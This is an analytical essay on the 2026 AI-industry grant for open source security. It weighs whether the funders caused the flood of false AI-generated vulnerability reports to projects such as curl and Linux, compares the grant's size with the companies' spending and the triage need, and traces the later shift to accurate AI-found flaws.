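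"Bribed" is the wrong word for the March grant, because people who pay bribes normally hide them, and the foundation named all seven funders and the total in a press release. The more reasonable worry behind the word is that an organisation that depends on AI companies for money will be slow to criticise them. The release partly supports this worry, since the foundation wrote about "automated systems" without mentioning who had built them. But the foundation also included Kroah-Hartman's complaint about AI tools, which it would probably have cut if it had sold its opinion.

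Schestowitz aimed his accusation at the recipient, but it would be better aimed at the donors. The funders presented themselves as rescuers, and most described the flood as though it had no cause. Several recommended their own AI products as the remedy. Kotsovinos and Flynn opened Google's post by claiming that the company had championed open source for more than 20 years. Neither they nor the foundation published a budget or a timetable. A company that wanted the credit more than the result might have acted the same way.

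A company could make this grant for both publicity and self-protection. The funders need open source software to be secure because their businesses depend on it. IT Brew pointed out that Google's Android is based on Linux, that OpenAI runs its large models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, and that Amazon's customers run Linux on its cloud. Self-protection explains the grant at least as well as publicity does. It also explains why Microsoft and Google were already funding Alpha-Omega in 2022, before there was a flood of AI reports to apologise for.

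Outsiders cannot observe motives, and a press release full of executives' statements is normal for any corporate donation. Critics can make the charge that the grant was mainly for show testable by turning it into a prediction that little of the money reached maintainers after the announcement and that the funders changed little about their own products.

### The size of the grant

Rudra came close to this charge when he wrote that companies with deep pockets needed to do better, but he did not say how much would have been enough. The complaint can be made precise in two ways, which can lead to different conclusions.

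One way to judge the grant's size is to compare it with what the donors could afford. If the five groups paid equal shares, each gave $2.5 million, a very small amount for companies of this size. That suggests how much the problem mattered to them. It also partly supports the charge that the grant was public relations, because a rich company can buy a good deal of favourable coverage for that price. But it does not show that the grant was inadequate. A billionaire could pay for a village's new well with a tiny share of their wealth and still solve the village's problem.

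The grant can also be compared with the work to be done, which matters more to maintainers. Kroah-Hartman's list makes a rough calculation possible. Divided equally among 500 projects, $12.5 million is $25,000 each. If each project has one to five developers, each developer would get a one-time payment of $5,000 to $25,000. That would pay for weeks or months of triage, depending on where the developer lives, but reports would keep arriving after the money ran out.

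The calculation is unfair to the managers in one respect, because they did not plan to hand the money out in equal shares. Once someone has paid to build a tool that checks incoming reports, or one that developers can run on their own machines, thousands of projects can use it. The $12.5 million is a substantial budget for such tools but not for maintainers' wages, and Woodward had listed maintainers' lack of time among the problems that fixing individual flaws would not solve.

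The complaint about the grant's size grew more pressing as the year went on. In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, called on technology companies to pay for securing open source code, according to *Failles générées par l'IA* on the French site Goodtech. By then people were using AI to find far more vulnerabilities than they had in the winter. Goodtech reported 13,000 in a single month.

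## Did the funders cause the flood?

The charge that the funders caused the flood implies four claims that critics seldom separate: that maintainers would not have faced it without these companies' tools, that the companies could have foreseen it, that they could have prevented it cheaply, and that they owe the cost of repair. Evidence for one claim may do little to support another. For example, a company may have foreseen the harm without having a cheap way to stop it.

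### From the model to the maintainer

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open source projects, includes a false report that shows most of the steps. Anthropic trained the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sold access to it. A tool called Argus Security used the model to examine Browser-use, software that lets AI agents operate a web browser. The resulting report claimed several vulnerabilities. One depended on an attacker changing a web address in the code so that the program would contact a server the attacker chose. Someone then had to read the report and explain that the address was a fixed constant, which no attacker could change.

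The sender of such a report also needs a motive and a channel. Some projects pay bounties, and at others the hope of credit may be enough. Ashley Wolf wrote in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) that the contributor may get the credit or the CVE while the maintainer gets the burden. The channel is a platform such as HackerOne or GitHub, and the maintainer has to answer the report because it might be real.

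An OpenClaw agent can do all of this without anyone reading the report first, but the software doesn't include a model. According to LWN's *Weekly Edition for February 19, 2026*, the user supplies either a model running on their own computer or a key to a commercial service such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The funders are therefore involved at different stages of the process.

| Funder | Part in the chain |
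|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains and sells models |
| OpenAI | Trains and sells models; OpenClaw's creator announced in February 2026 that he was joining it |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Trains and sells models; pays bounties for flaws in its own open source code |
| AWS | Hosts models for customers; sells tools for building agents and writing code |
| Microsoft, including GitHub | Sells a coding assistant, Copilot; hosts projects and delivers reports to them |

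A model developer contributes most directly, since its product generates the false claim. AWS provides computing and access to models, which customers could also get elsewhere. GitHub may have no part in writing a report, but it can see when one account is sending material to hundreds of projects, which a single maintainer cannot. For most of curl's flood, HackerOne delivered the reports and curl's own bounty offered the reward, so neither step involved the funders.

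### Which models wrote the false reports

Nobody appears to have published a count of false security reports by model. Liu and colleagues categorized what AI did in each report, such as finding the bug or writing it up, but not whose model did it. Both cases they reproduce involve Claude, and in one, Claude was right and the maintainer promised a fix. Stenberg has spoken of people who ask ChatGPT to find a security problem, but only as an example. A developer quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) complained of "script kiddies opening Cursor". None of the funders makes Cursor, a code editor that lets users choose among several companies' models, so even knowing the product may not reveal whose model was used.

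Asking the senders would not fill the gap, because few disclose that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop in a search of 10,000 popular GitHub projects. Senders disclosed AI use at the outset in only 14% of them, and in under 2% more after a maintainer asked. The study covers only pull requests, but curl's compulsory question about AI worked no better for security reports.

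The model developers could find out more than anyone else about whether their chatbots wrote the reports. Because curl publishes the reports it rejects, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could search their stored prompts and replies for matching text, as far as their privacy rules and storage periods allow. None of them is known to have done so.

Without such a search, the case against the funders rests on their place in the market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make some of the most widely used models, so people probably used those models to write a large part of the false reports. That is a fair inference about the three companies together, but it doesn't show how much blame each deserves, and it is little evidence against AWS or Microsoft. The evidence is much stronger against AI developers in general than against these seven funders.

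Researchers know more about the senders. Liu and colleagues identified 3,000 reports that involved AI, from 2,316 accounts. Raskin and colleagues counted 1,074 authors behind the pull requests they studied, most of whom had opened only one, though one had opened 52. One person may have several accounts, since someone banned from a project can register again. Still, the senders seem to be a large crowd who each submit one or two things, rather than a handful of spammers. When so many strangers make the same mistake, the tools they share are probably part of the cause.

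In most of the 3,000 reports, a person had run into a problem and then asked AI for help, and maintainers confirmed these about as often as other reports from the same project and quarter. In 396 reports, AI had found the supposed bug. When maintainers rejected one of those, they were about 14 percentage points more likely to cite an incorrect claim than when they rejected a report with no known AI involvement. The study covers public bug reports, while most security reports are private, so it is only weak evidence of what happened at curl. It suggests that the trouble came less from AI-written text in general than from people asking a model to find flaws that nobody had encountered.

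### Would the flood have come without these companies?

Maintainers received bad reports long before chatbots. Wolf pointed out that Mozilla and GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, built formal triage systems because most incoming bug reports needed filtering, and that automated scanners later added waves of reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) cites a 2021 study of why some bug bounty reports are invalid. In 2021, GitHub began letting maintainers limit who could approve pull requests because "spammy" approvals were common. Node.js was closing about a third of researchers' reports as not applicable before ChatGPT came out.

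This history shows that careless senders and bounties can cause trouble by themselves, but they don't explain why reports to curl, Log4j and Node.js all jumped in the same winter. Two of the three projects had run bounties for years without such a jump, and people had not suddenly become greedier. The obvious change was the availability of cheap, capable AI tools, so AI tools as a class were very probably necessary for a flood on this scale.

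It is much harder to show that the flood depended on these five groups. OpenClaw can run on a downloaded model, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek, neither of which is among the funders, both offer models for download. Liu and colleagues used Z.ai's GLM 5.3 to classify all their reports, then repeated the work with a DeepSeek model. A model that can sort more than a hundred thousand bug reports can easily write a false one, since that takes less skill than finding a real flaw.

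Those are 2026 models, though, and curl was already struggling in 2025. Many of the people who pasted code into a chatbot would not have bothered to download and set up a model. If the five groups had offered nothing, the flood would probably have started later and grown more slowly, until another company offered a service as easy to use.

Removing any one funder would have changed even less, because its customers could have switched to a rival, but this is a weak defence. If five factories each release enough waste to kill the fish in a river, no single factory is necessary for the harm, and each could excuse itself by pointing to the other four. A better test is whether each funder contributed substantially. The three main model developers probably did. GitHub contributed mostly to the flood of pull requests, as the channel they came through, and the case against AWS is weaker.

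### What the companies could have known

Stenberg publicly warned about invented security reports in January 2024, and Larson wrote about the same problem at other projects that December. Microsoft and Google had reason to worry earlier, because in March 2023 people at Alpha-Omega, which they funded, had discussed the risk of spamming maintainers with automatic fixes. GitHub had seen the effects of one-click contributions in 2021.

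The companies could have foreseen some bad reports without foreseeing a flood of them. In curl's running totals up to early 2025, about one report in seven was still real, and a company that looked at those totals in 2024 could reasonably have thought that maintainers were coping. By the summer of 2025, Stenberg had written publicly about the collapse in report quality and published his estimate of the hours lost to it, so the companies could no longer say they didn't know. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched automated code security products after that.

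Google had the clearest view of the problem because it received such reports itself. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) says that the company warned in March 2026 about a massive surge of AI-generated reports, some of them describing bugs that did not exist. Yet Google spent much of the year praising AI for making bugs faster and easier to find, and its executives called some of the tools a "game changer". These positions are consistent, since the same technology also finds real flaws, and a company may foresee a harm and judge that the benefits outweigh it. But a company that makes this judgement accepts the harm knowingly, and volunteers had no say in the decision.

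### Measures at the source

Whether the companies could have prevented the flood cheaply depends on the measure. The simplest seems to be making chatbots refuse to look for security flaws. This would prevent many false reports, but maintainers and honest researchers would lose the tools too. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. A model cannot reliably tell whether the person pasting in code maintains it or hopes to collect a bounty on it, and users can remove refusals from a model they have downloaded.

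A narrower refusal would do less damage. A model could decline to write up a suspected flaw as confirmed until somebody had run a test that triggered it. Findings by Liu and colleagues give some support for this. When AI had helped to reproduce a bug, the odds that maintainers confirmed the report were about 2.25 times as high, after the researchers adjusted for differences between projects and periods. AI help with writing made no measurable difference. But the test has to be real. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 test cases that AI had explicitly generated (24%), compared with 5% of the others. None of the funders appears to have announced such a rule for its chatbots.

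Google does apply similar rules to what it sends maintainers itself. Kilian and Ingram (2026) conceded in *From Finding to Fixing* that scanners that rely only on AI agents often produce many false positives. Their system starts with OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that feeds programs unusual input until one crashes, so there is a real crash before any AI is involved. CodeMender then writes a patch, the system tests it in isolation, and during the trial phase a Google engineer reads it before a maintainer does. Projects that restrict AI code receive no patches. These rules show that Google knows how to keep AI output from wasting maintainers' time, but they do not apply to a stranger who asks Google's Gemini to find a hole in curl.

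Careful checking also takes the sender time. Liu and colleagues tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, the technique behind OSS-Fuzz. They reran every test on the latest version, and colleagues checked the reports for misunderstandings before submission. Maintainers had confirmed 37 and rejected two when the researchers wrote up the results. Fuzzing starts from an actual crash, so these bugs were easier to check than a flaw that a chatbot reports from reading the code. The result still suggests that an hour of the sender's time can save a maintainer several, so the sender can often prevent a false report with less effort than anyone else, including the model developer.

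Disclosure rules are easy to adopt but weak, because they depend on honesty. Many coding tools already log the user's prompts and the resulting changes, and Baltes et al. suggest that the companies that make these tools could attach the log to pull requests automatically. The log would not include text copied from a chatbot in a browser, which is probably how many of the false security reports began. Baltes et al. therefore want projects to demand the same evidence from everyone, whether or not they admit to using AI.

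GitHub has done more than the other funders to control what projects receive. Wolf announced in February 2026 that projects could restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off. On 17 June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project at one time (GitHub, 2026). It extended the cap to whole organisations in August (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit. In the same piece, a developer at OpenClaw, which is itself an AI agent, welcomed the cap because the project had been building its own bots to fight spam.

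The cap stops one person from flooding one project with pull requests, but most of the people in Raskin and colleagues' data had opened only one bad pull request, so a limit of two or three would not have stopped them. GitHub concedes that the cap "does nothing" about someone who opens pull requests across hundreds of projects at once, and it was still exploring controls for that. It was also developing a similar limit on issues, which are public bug reports. The cap does not cover private security reports, which GitHub also handles. Those were increasing in 2026, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*.

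Reputation rules are more relevant to the problem of security reports. The best example, the Signal score that Node.js used, belongs to HackerOne, which is not a funder. GitHub plans to exempt contributors from its cap automatically if they have an older account or an accepted pull request. OpenSSF, one of the grant's managers, was still asking for comments on its guidance about AI-generated junk reports two months after the grant was announced, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). GitHub recognises that all such rules fall hardest on well-meaning newcomers.

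Funders can also limit reports by changing their bounty rules, as Google did three times in 2026. Three days after the grant, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that the company would no longer accept AI-generated submissions to its open source bounty. In its own, milder statement, Google demanded "higher-quality proof", such as a crash that OSS-Fuzz could reproduce. By early May it had announced changes to its Android and Chrome rewards to favour quality over volume, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). On 1 October it stopped taking new reports of product vulnerabilities in its open source code until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability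 Reports* (2026).

Google's experience weakens the claim that prevention was easy. It trains leading models, employs security staff and had good reason to keep false reports out of its own programme, yet it still ended up turning reports away. However, people may have used other companies' models, which Google can't change. Its experience also supports the critics, because it shows how quickly a company acts when its own employees have to read the reports. GitHub is the funder most open to the charge of neglecting an easy remedy. A cap on open pull requests is a modest feature for a company of its size, and it arrived more than four years after the limit on approvals.

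### Who should pay

The time that maintainers spend checking reports is an externality, as *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* also argues. Neither the AI company nor its customer has a financial reason to consider that time, so maintainers receive more unchecked reports than they would if either had to pay for it.

Suppose, for example, that a report costs its sender $1 in time and fees, a real flaw earns $500, as a minor one did at curl, and checking the report takes a maintainer two hours worth $50 each. Somebody who cares only about money will send any report with a better than 1 in 500 chance of being real. If the sender also had to pay the $100 for checking, the chance would have to be better than about 1 in 5. At that threshold, most of the reports that wore down the curl team would not have been worth sending.

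The usual remedy is to charge whoever causes the harm a fee or tax, so that they consider it before acting. A one-time grant can compensate maintainers for some of the harm, but even if the funders owe the money, the grant does not discourage people from sending more false reports. A refundable deposit for each report would discourage them. curl had no way to handle the payments, but a large platform such as GitHub probably could.

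Baltes et al. prefer to describe the problem as a tragedy of the commons. In the classic example, each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, and together they ruin it. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time. This comparison spreads responsibility more widely than a story of polluters and victims. Baltes et al. ask contributors to check their work, tool developers to make checking easier, and platforms to give maintainers control over what comes in. On funding, they suggest that companies that rely on open source consider helping foundations measure the burden, which gives the funders a reason to pay even if they did not cause the flood.

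The most direct reply to the critics is that people chose to send these reports. Stenberg, who has suffered more from them than almost anyone, told his FOSDEM audience that the problem is not really AI but humans. Nobody forces a user to forward a chatbot's answer unread, and we do not normally hold kitchen knife makers responsible for stabbings. This reply is convincing for senders who asked a chatbot to make a flaw sound alarming, but less so for the many who sincerely believed what they had read. Unlike a knife, a chatbot can give its user false information. If it reports a flaw in a nonexistent function, it has failed at the task its user gave it, and its maker bears some responsibility, more so if the maker's advertising led the user to trust the answer. Stenberg said in the same talk that people would keep sending such reports as long as "marketing says this works" and sending them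 stayed easy.

Bounties also get some of the blame, because they encourage people to submit reports on the off chance of a reward. Curl was not alone in deciding that the rewards did more harm than good. Heise online's *Due to AI* reports that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open source projects, stopped taking submissions at the end of March, and that Nextcloud began to accept only reports that the sender had verified by hand and could prove with screenshots. But projects without bounties also reported floods, and curl's rules had worked well for about six years. It seems unfair to blame volunteers for a reward scheme that became unworkable only when other people's products changed.

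Critics answer both replies by pointing out that sellers profit while volunteers bear the burden. This is broadly right, although a company may earn nothing from a user of its free chatbot. The complaint holds even without profit, because the companies decide how cheap and easy their tools are and gain users from that decision, while maintainers had no part in it. Two of the funders have come close to agreeing, though they promise help without saying that they owe it. Wolf wrote that GitHub has "a responsibility to help you manage what comes through the door". AWS wrote that responsibility "cannot and should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers", without specifying who should take the rest.

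The argument that the funders owe a debt is reasonable, but it applies to everyone who supplies such models. A fair share for each company would depend on how much its models had contributed to the flood, which nobody has measured. Critics who name only the seven funders single out companies that gave money and leave out developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, which gave nothing to this grant.

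## How $12.5 million compares with AI spending and with the need

In *Open source isn't a tip jar*, a March 2026 opinion piece in The Register, the technology reporter Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols argued that the $12.5 million was tiny compared with the funders' combined market value, which he estimated at about $7.7 trillion. For someone who makes $100,000 a year, he wrote, "that's about 16 cents".

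The division is correct, but the comparison mixes wealth with income. A company's market value is what investors would pay for its expected future profits, while a salary is one year's income. The 16 cents would apply to someone whose total wealth is $100,000. Tala, who founded a Chilean payments company, used annual revenue instead in *$12.5 Million for the Code That Runs the World*. Tala put the combined revenue of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI at about $1.4 trillion. The grant is 0.0009% of that, equivalent to 88 cents on a salary of $100,000. Comparing income with income makes the funders look about five times as generous as Vaughan-Nichols suggested.

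Tala also calculated that Amazon takes in $12.5 million in about nine minutes, Alphabet in 16, Microsoft in 23 and OpenAI in five and a half hours. These times are for the whole grant, which no company paid alone. If each of the five groups paid a fifth, as AWS did, Amazon would have taken in its share in less than two minutes and OpenAI in a little over an hour.

FOSS Force's *Cloud Czars Treat Open Source Like They Do California* (2026) cited Vaughan-Nichols but went further than he did, and said the biggest technology companies "have contributed just $12.5 million" to the biggest open source foundations. The $12.5 million was a single grant, and Alpha-Omega alone had already given out more than $20 million from Microsoft, Google, AWS and others.

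### Capital spending and money raised

Revenue is a poor measure of what these companies spend on AI, because much of Amazon's comes from shopping and much of Alphabet's from advertising. Capital spending, the money a company puts into lasting assets such as data centres and servers, is a better measure.

Several of these figures were public before the grant. Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Alphabet executives gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion on the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in its most recent quarter, 66% more than a year earlier, according to GeekWire. Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors, according to Cafétech's *Comment Anthropic a détrôné OpenAI*.

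On 31 March, two weeks after the $12.5 million grant, OpenAI said its latest funding round had raised $122 billion, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.

The last column of the table assumes that each group paid $2.5 million, which only AWS has confirmed.

| Spending or money raised | Amount | Whole grant as a share | $2.5 million as a share |
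|---|---|---|---|
| **Known by 17 March 2026** | | | |
| Amazon, capital spending planned for 2026 | $200 billion | 0.006% | 0.0013% |
| Alphabet, capital spending planned for 2026 | $175–185 billion | 0.007% | 0.0014% |
| Microsoft, capital spending in one quarter | $37.5 billion | 0.033% | 0.007% |
| Anthropic, private funding round | $30 billion | 0.042% | 0.008% |
| **Known later** | | | |
| OpenAI, funding round of March 2026 | $122 billion | 0.010% | 0.002% |

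At the same pace, Microsoft would spend $150 billion in a year. Adding Amazon's plan and the middle of Alphabet's range brings the total to $530 billion, or about $1 million a minute. At that rate, the three companies would spend the equivalent of the $12.5 million grant in a little over 12 minutes.

Not all of this money is for AI. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon's total includes warehouses and the rest of its delivery network. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the spending would be "predominantly in AWS", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. Even if only half of it went to AI, the grant would be about 0.0125% of that half.

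Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it immediately, according to Cafétech's *L'incessante quête de capitaux d'OpenAI*. The immediate part is 6,000 times what its subsidiary AWS gave Alpha-Omega in March. However, Amazon expects to earn the $15 billion back, and any donation looks small beside an investment.

These ratios measure what the funders could afford, and they change for reasons unrelated to maintainers. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the grant is 0.014% of that. If Alphabet roughly doubles its spending as planned, the ratio will fall by about half, but volunteer maintainers will be no worse off as a result.

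### How much triage the money could buy

At an assumed $100 an hour, $12.5 million would pay for 125,000 hours of maintainers' time, or about 62 people working full time for a year. Using Robinson's figure of two to eight hours per report, they could triage roughly 15,600 to 62,500 reports. This is an illustration, since nobody planned to spend the whole grant on triage, and the result depends heavily on the hourly rate.

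| Cost of an hour | Hours bought | Reports at eight hours each | Reports at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 250,000 | 31,300 | 125,000 |
| $100 | 125,000 | 15,600 | 62,500 |
| $200 | 62,500 | 7,800 | 31,300 |

Most maintainers earn much less than any of these rates for their open source work. The Register cited a 2024 survey by the company Tidelift in which 60% of maintainers were unpaid, and only 26% of the rest earned more than $1,000 a year. A low rate would in theory let the grant fund more hours of work, but maintainers with full-time jobs elsewhere may not have more time. The managers would then have to hire security engineers, who cost more and need time to learn each project's code.

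The curl project received 181 security reports in 2025. Triaging them would cost $36,000 to $145,000, assuming two to eight hours per report at $100 an hour. The grant could therefore pay for a year of the same workload at 86 to 345 projects. If all 500 projects on the list that Kroah-Hartman mentioned received as many reports as curl, triage would cost $18 million to $72 million a year.

Most of the 500 projects probably did not receive reports at curl's rate. Log4j received about two a month before the winter of 2025. If that was typical of the 500, triage would cost $2.4 million to $9.6 million a year, and the grant would last between one and five years. The grant would therefore be ample at the old rate but too small at curl's. Whether it is large enough depends mostly on how many reports projects receive, which a company's capital spending does not affect.

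Even the highest cost estimate for the 500 projects, $72 million a year, is about 0.014% of the three largest funders' annual capital spending. If the grant was too small for the work, these funders could easily have afforded to make up the difference.

The grant looks much smaller beside Alpha-Omega's ambitions. In the Linux Foundation's press release, Alpha-Omega co-founder Michael Winser spoke of bringing AI security assistance to "the hundreds of thousands of projects that power our world". Divided among 100,000 projects, the grant comes to $125 each, enough for an hour and a quarter of work at $100 an hour, which is less than the lowest estimate for triaging one report. Among 500,000 projects, it comes to $25 each. Alpha-Omega's target of 10,000 projects allows $1,250 each, enough to triage between one and six reports. At anything near that scale, the grant could pay only for shared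 tools and training, not for people's time.

Projects have security costs besides triage. OpenSSF estimates that the infrastructure and labour behind package registries cost millions of dollars a year. AI adds to that load. The Python registry gained 130,000 packages in 2025, almost as many as it held in 2018. Vaughan-Nichols cited an analysis that found about 80% of traffic to Maven Central, the main registry for Java, came from the largest cloud providers' infrastructure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds. Much of that traffic must come from their customers, but the companies earn money from those customers, so critics can reasonably ask them to help pay the registries' bills too.

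### The $150 million plan of 2022

In May 2022, five months after the discovery of a severe flaw in Log4j, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan*. It estimated a cost of about $150 million over two years for ten areas of work, including training developers, auditing code, responding to incidents and replacing programming languages that make memory errors easy. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged more than $30 million as a first instalment.

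The 2026 grant is less than half of the first pledges and a twelfth of the plan's full cost of $150 million, so it would have paid for about two months of the plan. The plan covered far more than triage, so $150 million is not an estimate of the cost of handling the surge in AI reports. But the foundation thought open source security needed that much before chatbots began writing reports, and those reports have since added to the work.

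No public account appears to match the six companies' pledges with payments, so it is unclear how much of the $30 million they paid. Some of the money may have gone into OpenSSF's own work or the companies' internal projects. The grants that outsiders can count are much smaller than the plan. In September 2022 Alpha-Omega announced a little over $1.5 million in grants. Its total after four years, just over $20 million, is about 13% of what the plan called for in two. Alpha-Omega was only one channel and started before the plan, so the gap does not prove that anyone broke a promise, but it is a good reason to ask for payment records when Google describes the 2026 money as a pledge.

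The $12.5 million looks better when compared with what companies have given. Alpha-Omega began with $5 million from Microsoft and Google, which the makers of the database immudb called a "paltry sum" at the time, according to Tala. The new grant is two and a half times as large. But Vaughan-Nichols pointed to a $20 million fund from HeroDevs, a far smaller company than Google or Microsoft, for maintainers of critical and often outdated components. The $20 million is also an announced total, so it needs the same caution, but it suggests that the five groups' joint contribution was modest even among open source funders.

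### Small grants, staff and free tools

Supporters of the grant have two replies to the complaint about its size. The first is that even a modest sum can achieve a lot when it is well targeted. Winser said that paying for audits and placing experts in projects had "proven that targeted investment works". AWS gave the example of the Rust Foundation, which looks after the Rust programming language. With Alpha-Omega's support in 2025, the foundation fully deployed Trusted Publishing, which lets developers release packages without storing a long-lived password that an attacker could steal. The feature is now available to every project on Rust's package registry.

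Tala accepted much of this. He credited Alpha-Omega with documenting 191 new CVEs and resolving more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords left in public code, and concluded: "The amount is insufficient. The model can work." These numbers show that the recipients did useful work, but not how much of it would have happened without the grants or whether more funding would have achieved as much per dollar.

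The examples are also all jobs that end (building a feature, auditing a program, upgrading a library). This limits the reply, because triage goes on for as long as people send reports. Even a tool that reduces the work needs somebody to maintain it.

Vaughan-Nichols concluded that maintainers should stop depending on donations and that heavy commercial users should pay for registry access, while the code itself stayed free. In *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, Seldo (2026) proposed that registries automatically pass a share of such fees to maintainers, because thirty years of voluntary schemes had failed to pay them. Either arrangement might not bring in more than $12.5 million at first, but the money would come every year, so maintainers could plan around it.

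The second reply is that companies give more than cash. Google has run OSS-Fuzz free for open source projects for years. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was offering maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits for its models and, in selected cases, its code security tool. This built on an earlier $1 million open source fund. In June 2026 all five groups joined Akrites, a shared incident response team for critical open source software that the Linux Foundation announced. A few experienced engineers on such a team could be worth more to a small project than a cheque, but the March press release gave no dollar figure for staff time, so it can't be added to the total.

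Usage credits are hard to value. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits, according to Zemlin, alongside $4 million in cash for open source organisations. If maintainers received the full $100 million in credits, the face value would be eight times the March grant. But the credits cover the whole project, whose partners include Apple, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies, and "up to" guarantees no minimum. The face value is also the price a customer would pay, which may be well above or below the company's cost of providing the service.

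The value of credits to a maintainer depends on the job. They can pay for a model to search code, draft a patch or try to reproduce a reported crash, and if that saves an hour of triage, it helps as much as $100 in cash at the rate assumed above. But they cannot pay a volunteer to take a day off from another job to check whether the model is right. GitHub's separate fund offered each project ten times as much in Azure credits as in cash, so a project short of people rather than computing power could spend only a small part of the package on people's time.

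## From false reports to accurate ones, February to December 2026

Most of the reports that overwhelmed curl and Log4j in the winter before the grant were false. By the summer of 2026, most reports to curl and the Linux kernel described real problems, so maintainers had to fix the problems as well as read the reports. One of the funders had announced this change five weeks before the grant.

### The 500 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found

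On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and said that the model had already found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic's security researchers put the model in an isolated environment with Python, debuggers and fuzzing tools, and gave it no special instructions or expertise. The model looked for memory corruption faults, such as buffer overflows, according to SC Media (2026). These faults are fairly easy to confirm, because running a test input shows whether it corrupts the memory.

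Anthropic described three of the flaws in detail. In Ghostscript, which processes PDF files, fuzzing and reading the code directly revealed nothing. The model then searched the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for places where the same mistake remained. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, it searched for function calls that often cause trouble and found several in a row that could overflow a buffer. The flaw in CGIF, which handles GIF images, arises because the compression method can occasionally make an image larger than the original. The model wrote its own demonstration that the flaw was real.

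An Anthropic employee or an outside researcher validated each of the 500 flaws, a step that the people who sent chatbot reports to curl had skipped. Anthropic then began reporting the flaws, and the maintainers of all three projects fixed theirs. In February, Anthropic was still validating, reporting and writing patches for others, so the 500 include flaws that had not yet been fixed.

The security writer Bruce Schneier called the results "amazing" in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026). Some of his readers disagreed, and their objections were fair because Anthropic was describing its own product. One pointed out that Anthropic had given details of only three flaws out of hundreds, and another that Ghostscript is so old and untidy that any tool would find something in it.

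Better evidence came a month later. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, reported that the same model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated their severity and classed 14 as high, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

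The method needed little skill. At a conference in March, Nicholas Carlini, another Anthropic researcher, showed a script of a few lines that went through a program file by file. For each file, it told the model that it was playing a hacking game and should find a vulnerability. LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* reported that older models had needed much more guidance. Carlini expected models that anyone can download to be able to do the same within about six months. His team had more than 500 kernel crashes that attackers might be able to exploit, and a person had to review each one because models still produced some false findings.

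### The kernel's security list

In 2025, Kroah-Hartman said the Linux kernel's security team was getting about one AI-hallucinated report a week, which he called "not bad overall" compared with other projects (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025).

Willy Tarreau, who also works on kernel security, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, with AI slop accounting for the whole increase. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, which is 35 to 70 a week if weekends were as busy as weekdays. Most were now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to keep up. Tarreau's figures imply seven or eight false reports a week in 2025, far more than Kroah-Hartman's one. The two may have had different months in mind, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only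 outright fabrications.

Kroah-Hartman discussed the improvement with The Register at KubeCon Europe, a conference for cloud developers, in an interview published on 26 March. The same day he joined an online discussion started by hanno (2026), who had suspected that Anthropic found real flaws in Firefox only because it could afford a team of top experts. After seeing similar results elsewhere, hanno was running out of reasons to doubt the tools. Kroah-Hartman replied "It is real" and linked to his interview, and a curl developer agreed. Maintainers' accounts are better evidence than a company's announcement. As LWN pointed out, maintainers probably have no financial reason to praise the tools, and Stenberg had complained about AI reports more loudly than almost anyone.

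Counts of published vulnerabilities support the maintainers' account less clearly. LWN reported that 6,243 CVE numbers were issued across all software in March, a monthly record. The kernel accounted for 64 in January, 191 in February and 171 in March. But Mondoo had counted 5,803 for the kernel in 2025, or more than 480 a month. Unless the two counts use different methods, the kernel project published fewer CVEs a month in early 2026 than in 2025, while its security team was receiving several times as many reports. CVE totals are therefore a poor measure of maintainers' workload.

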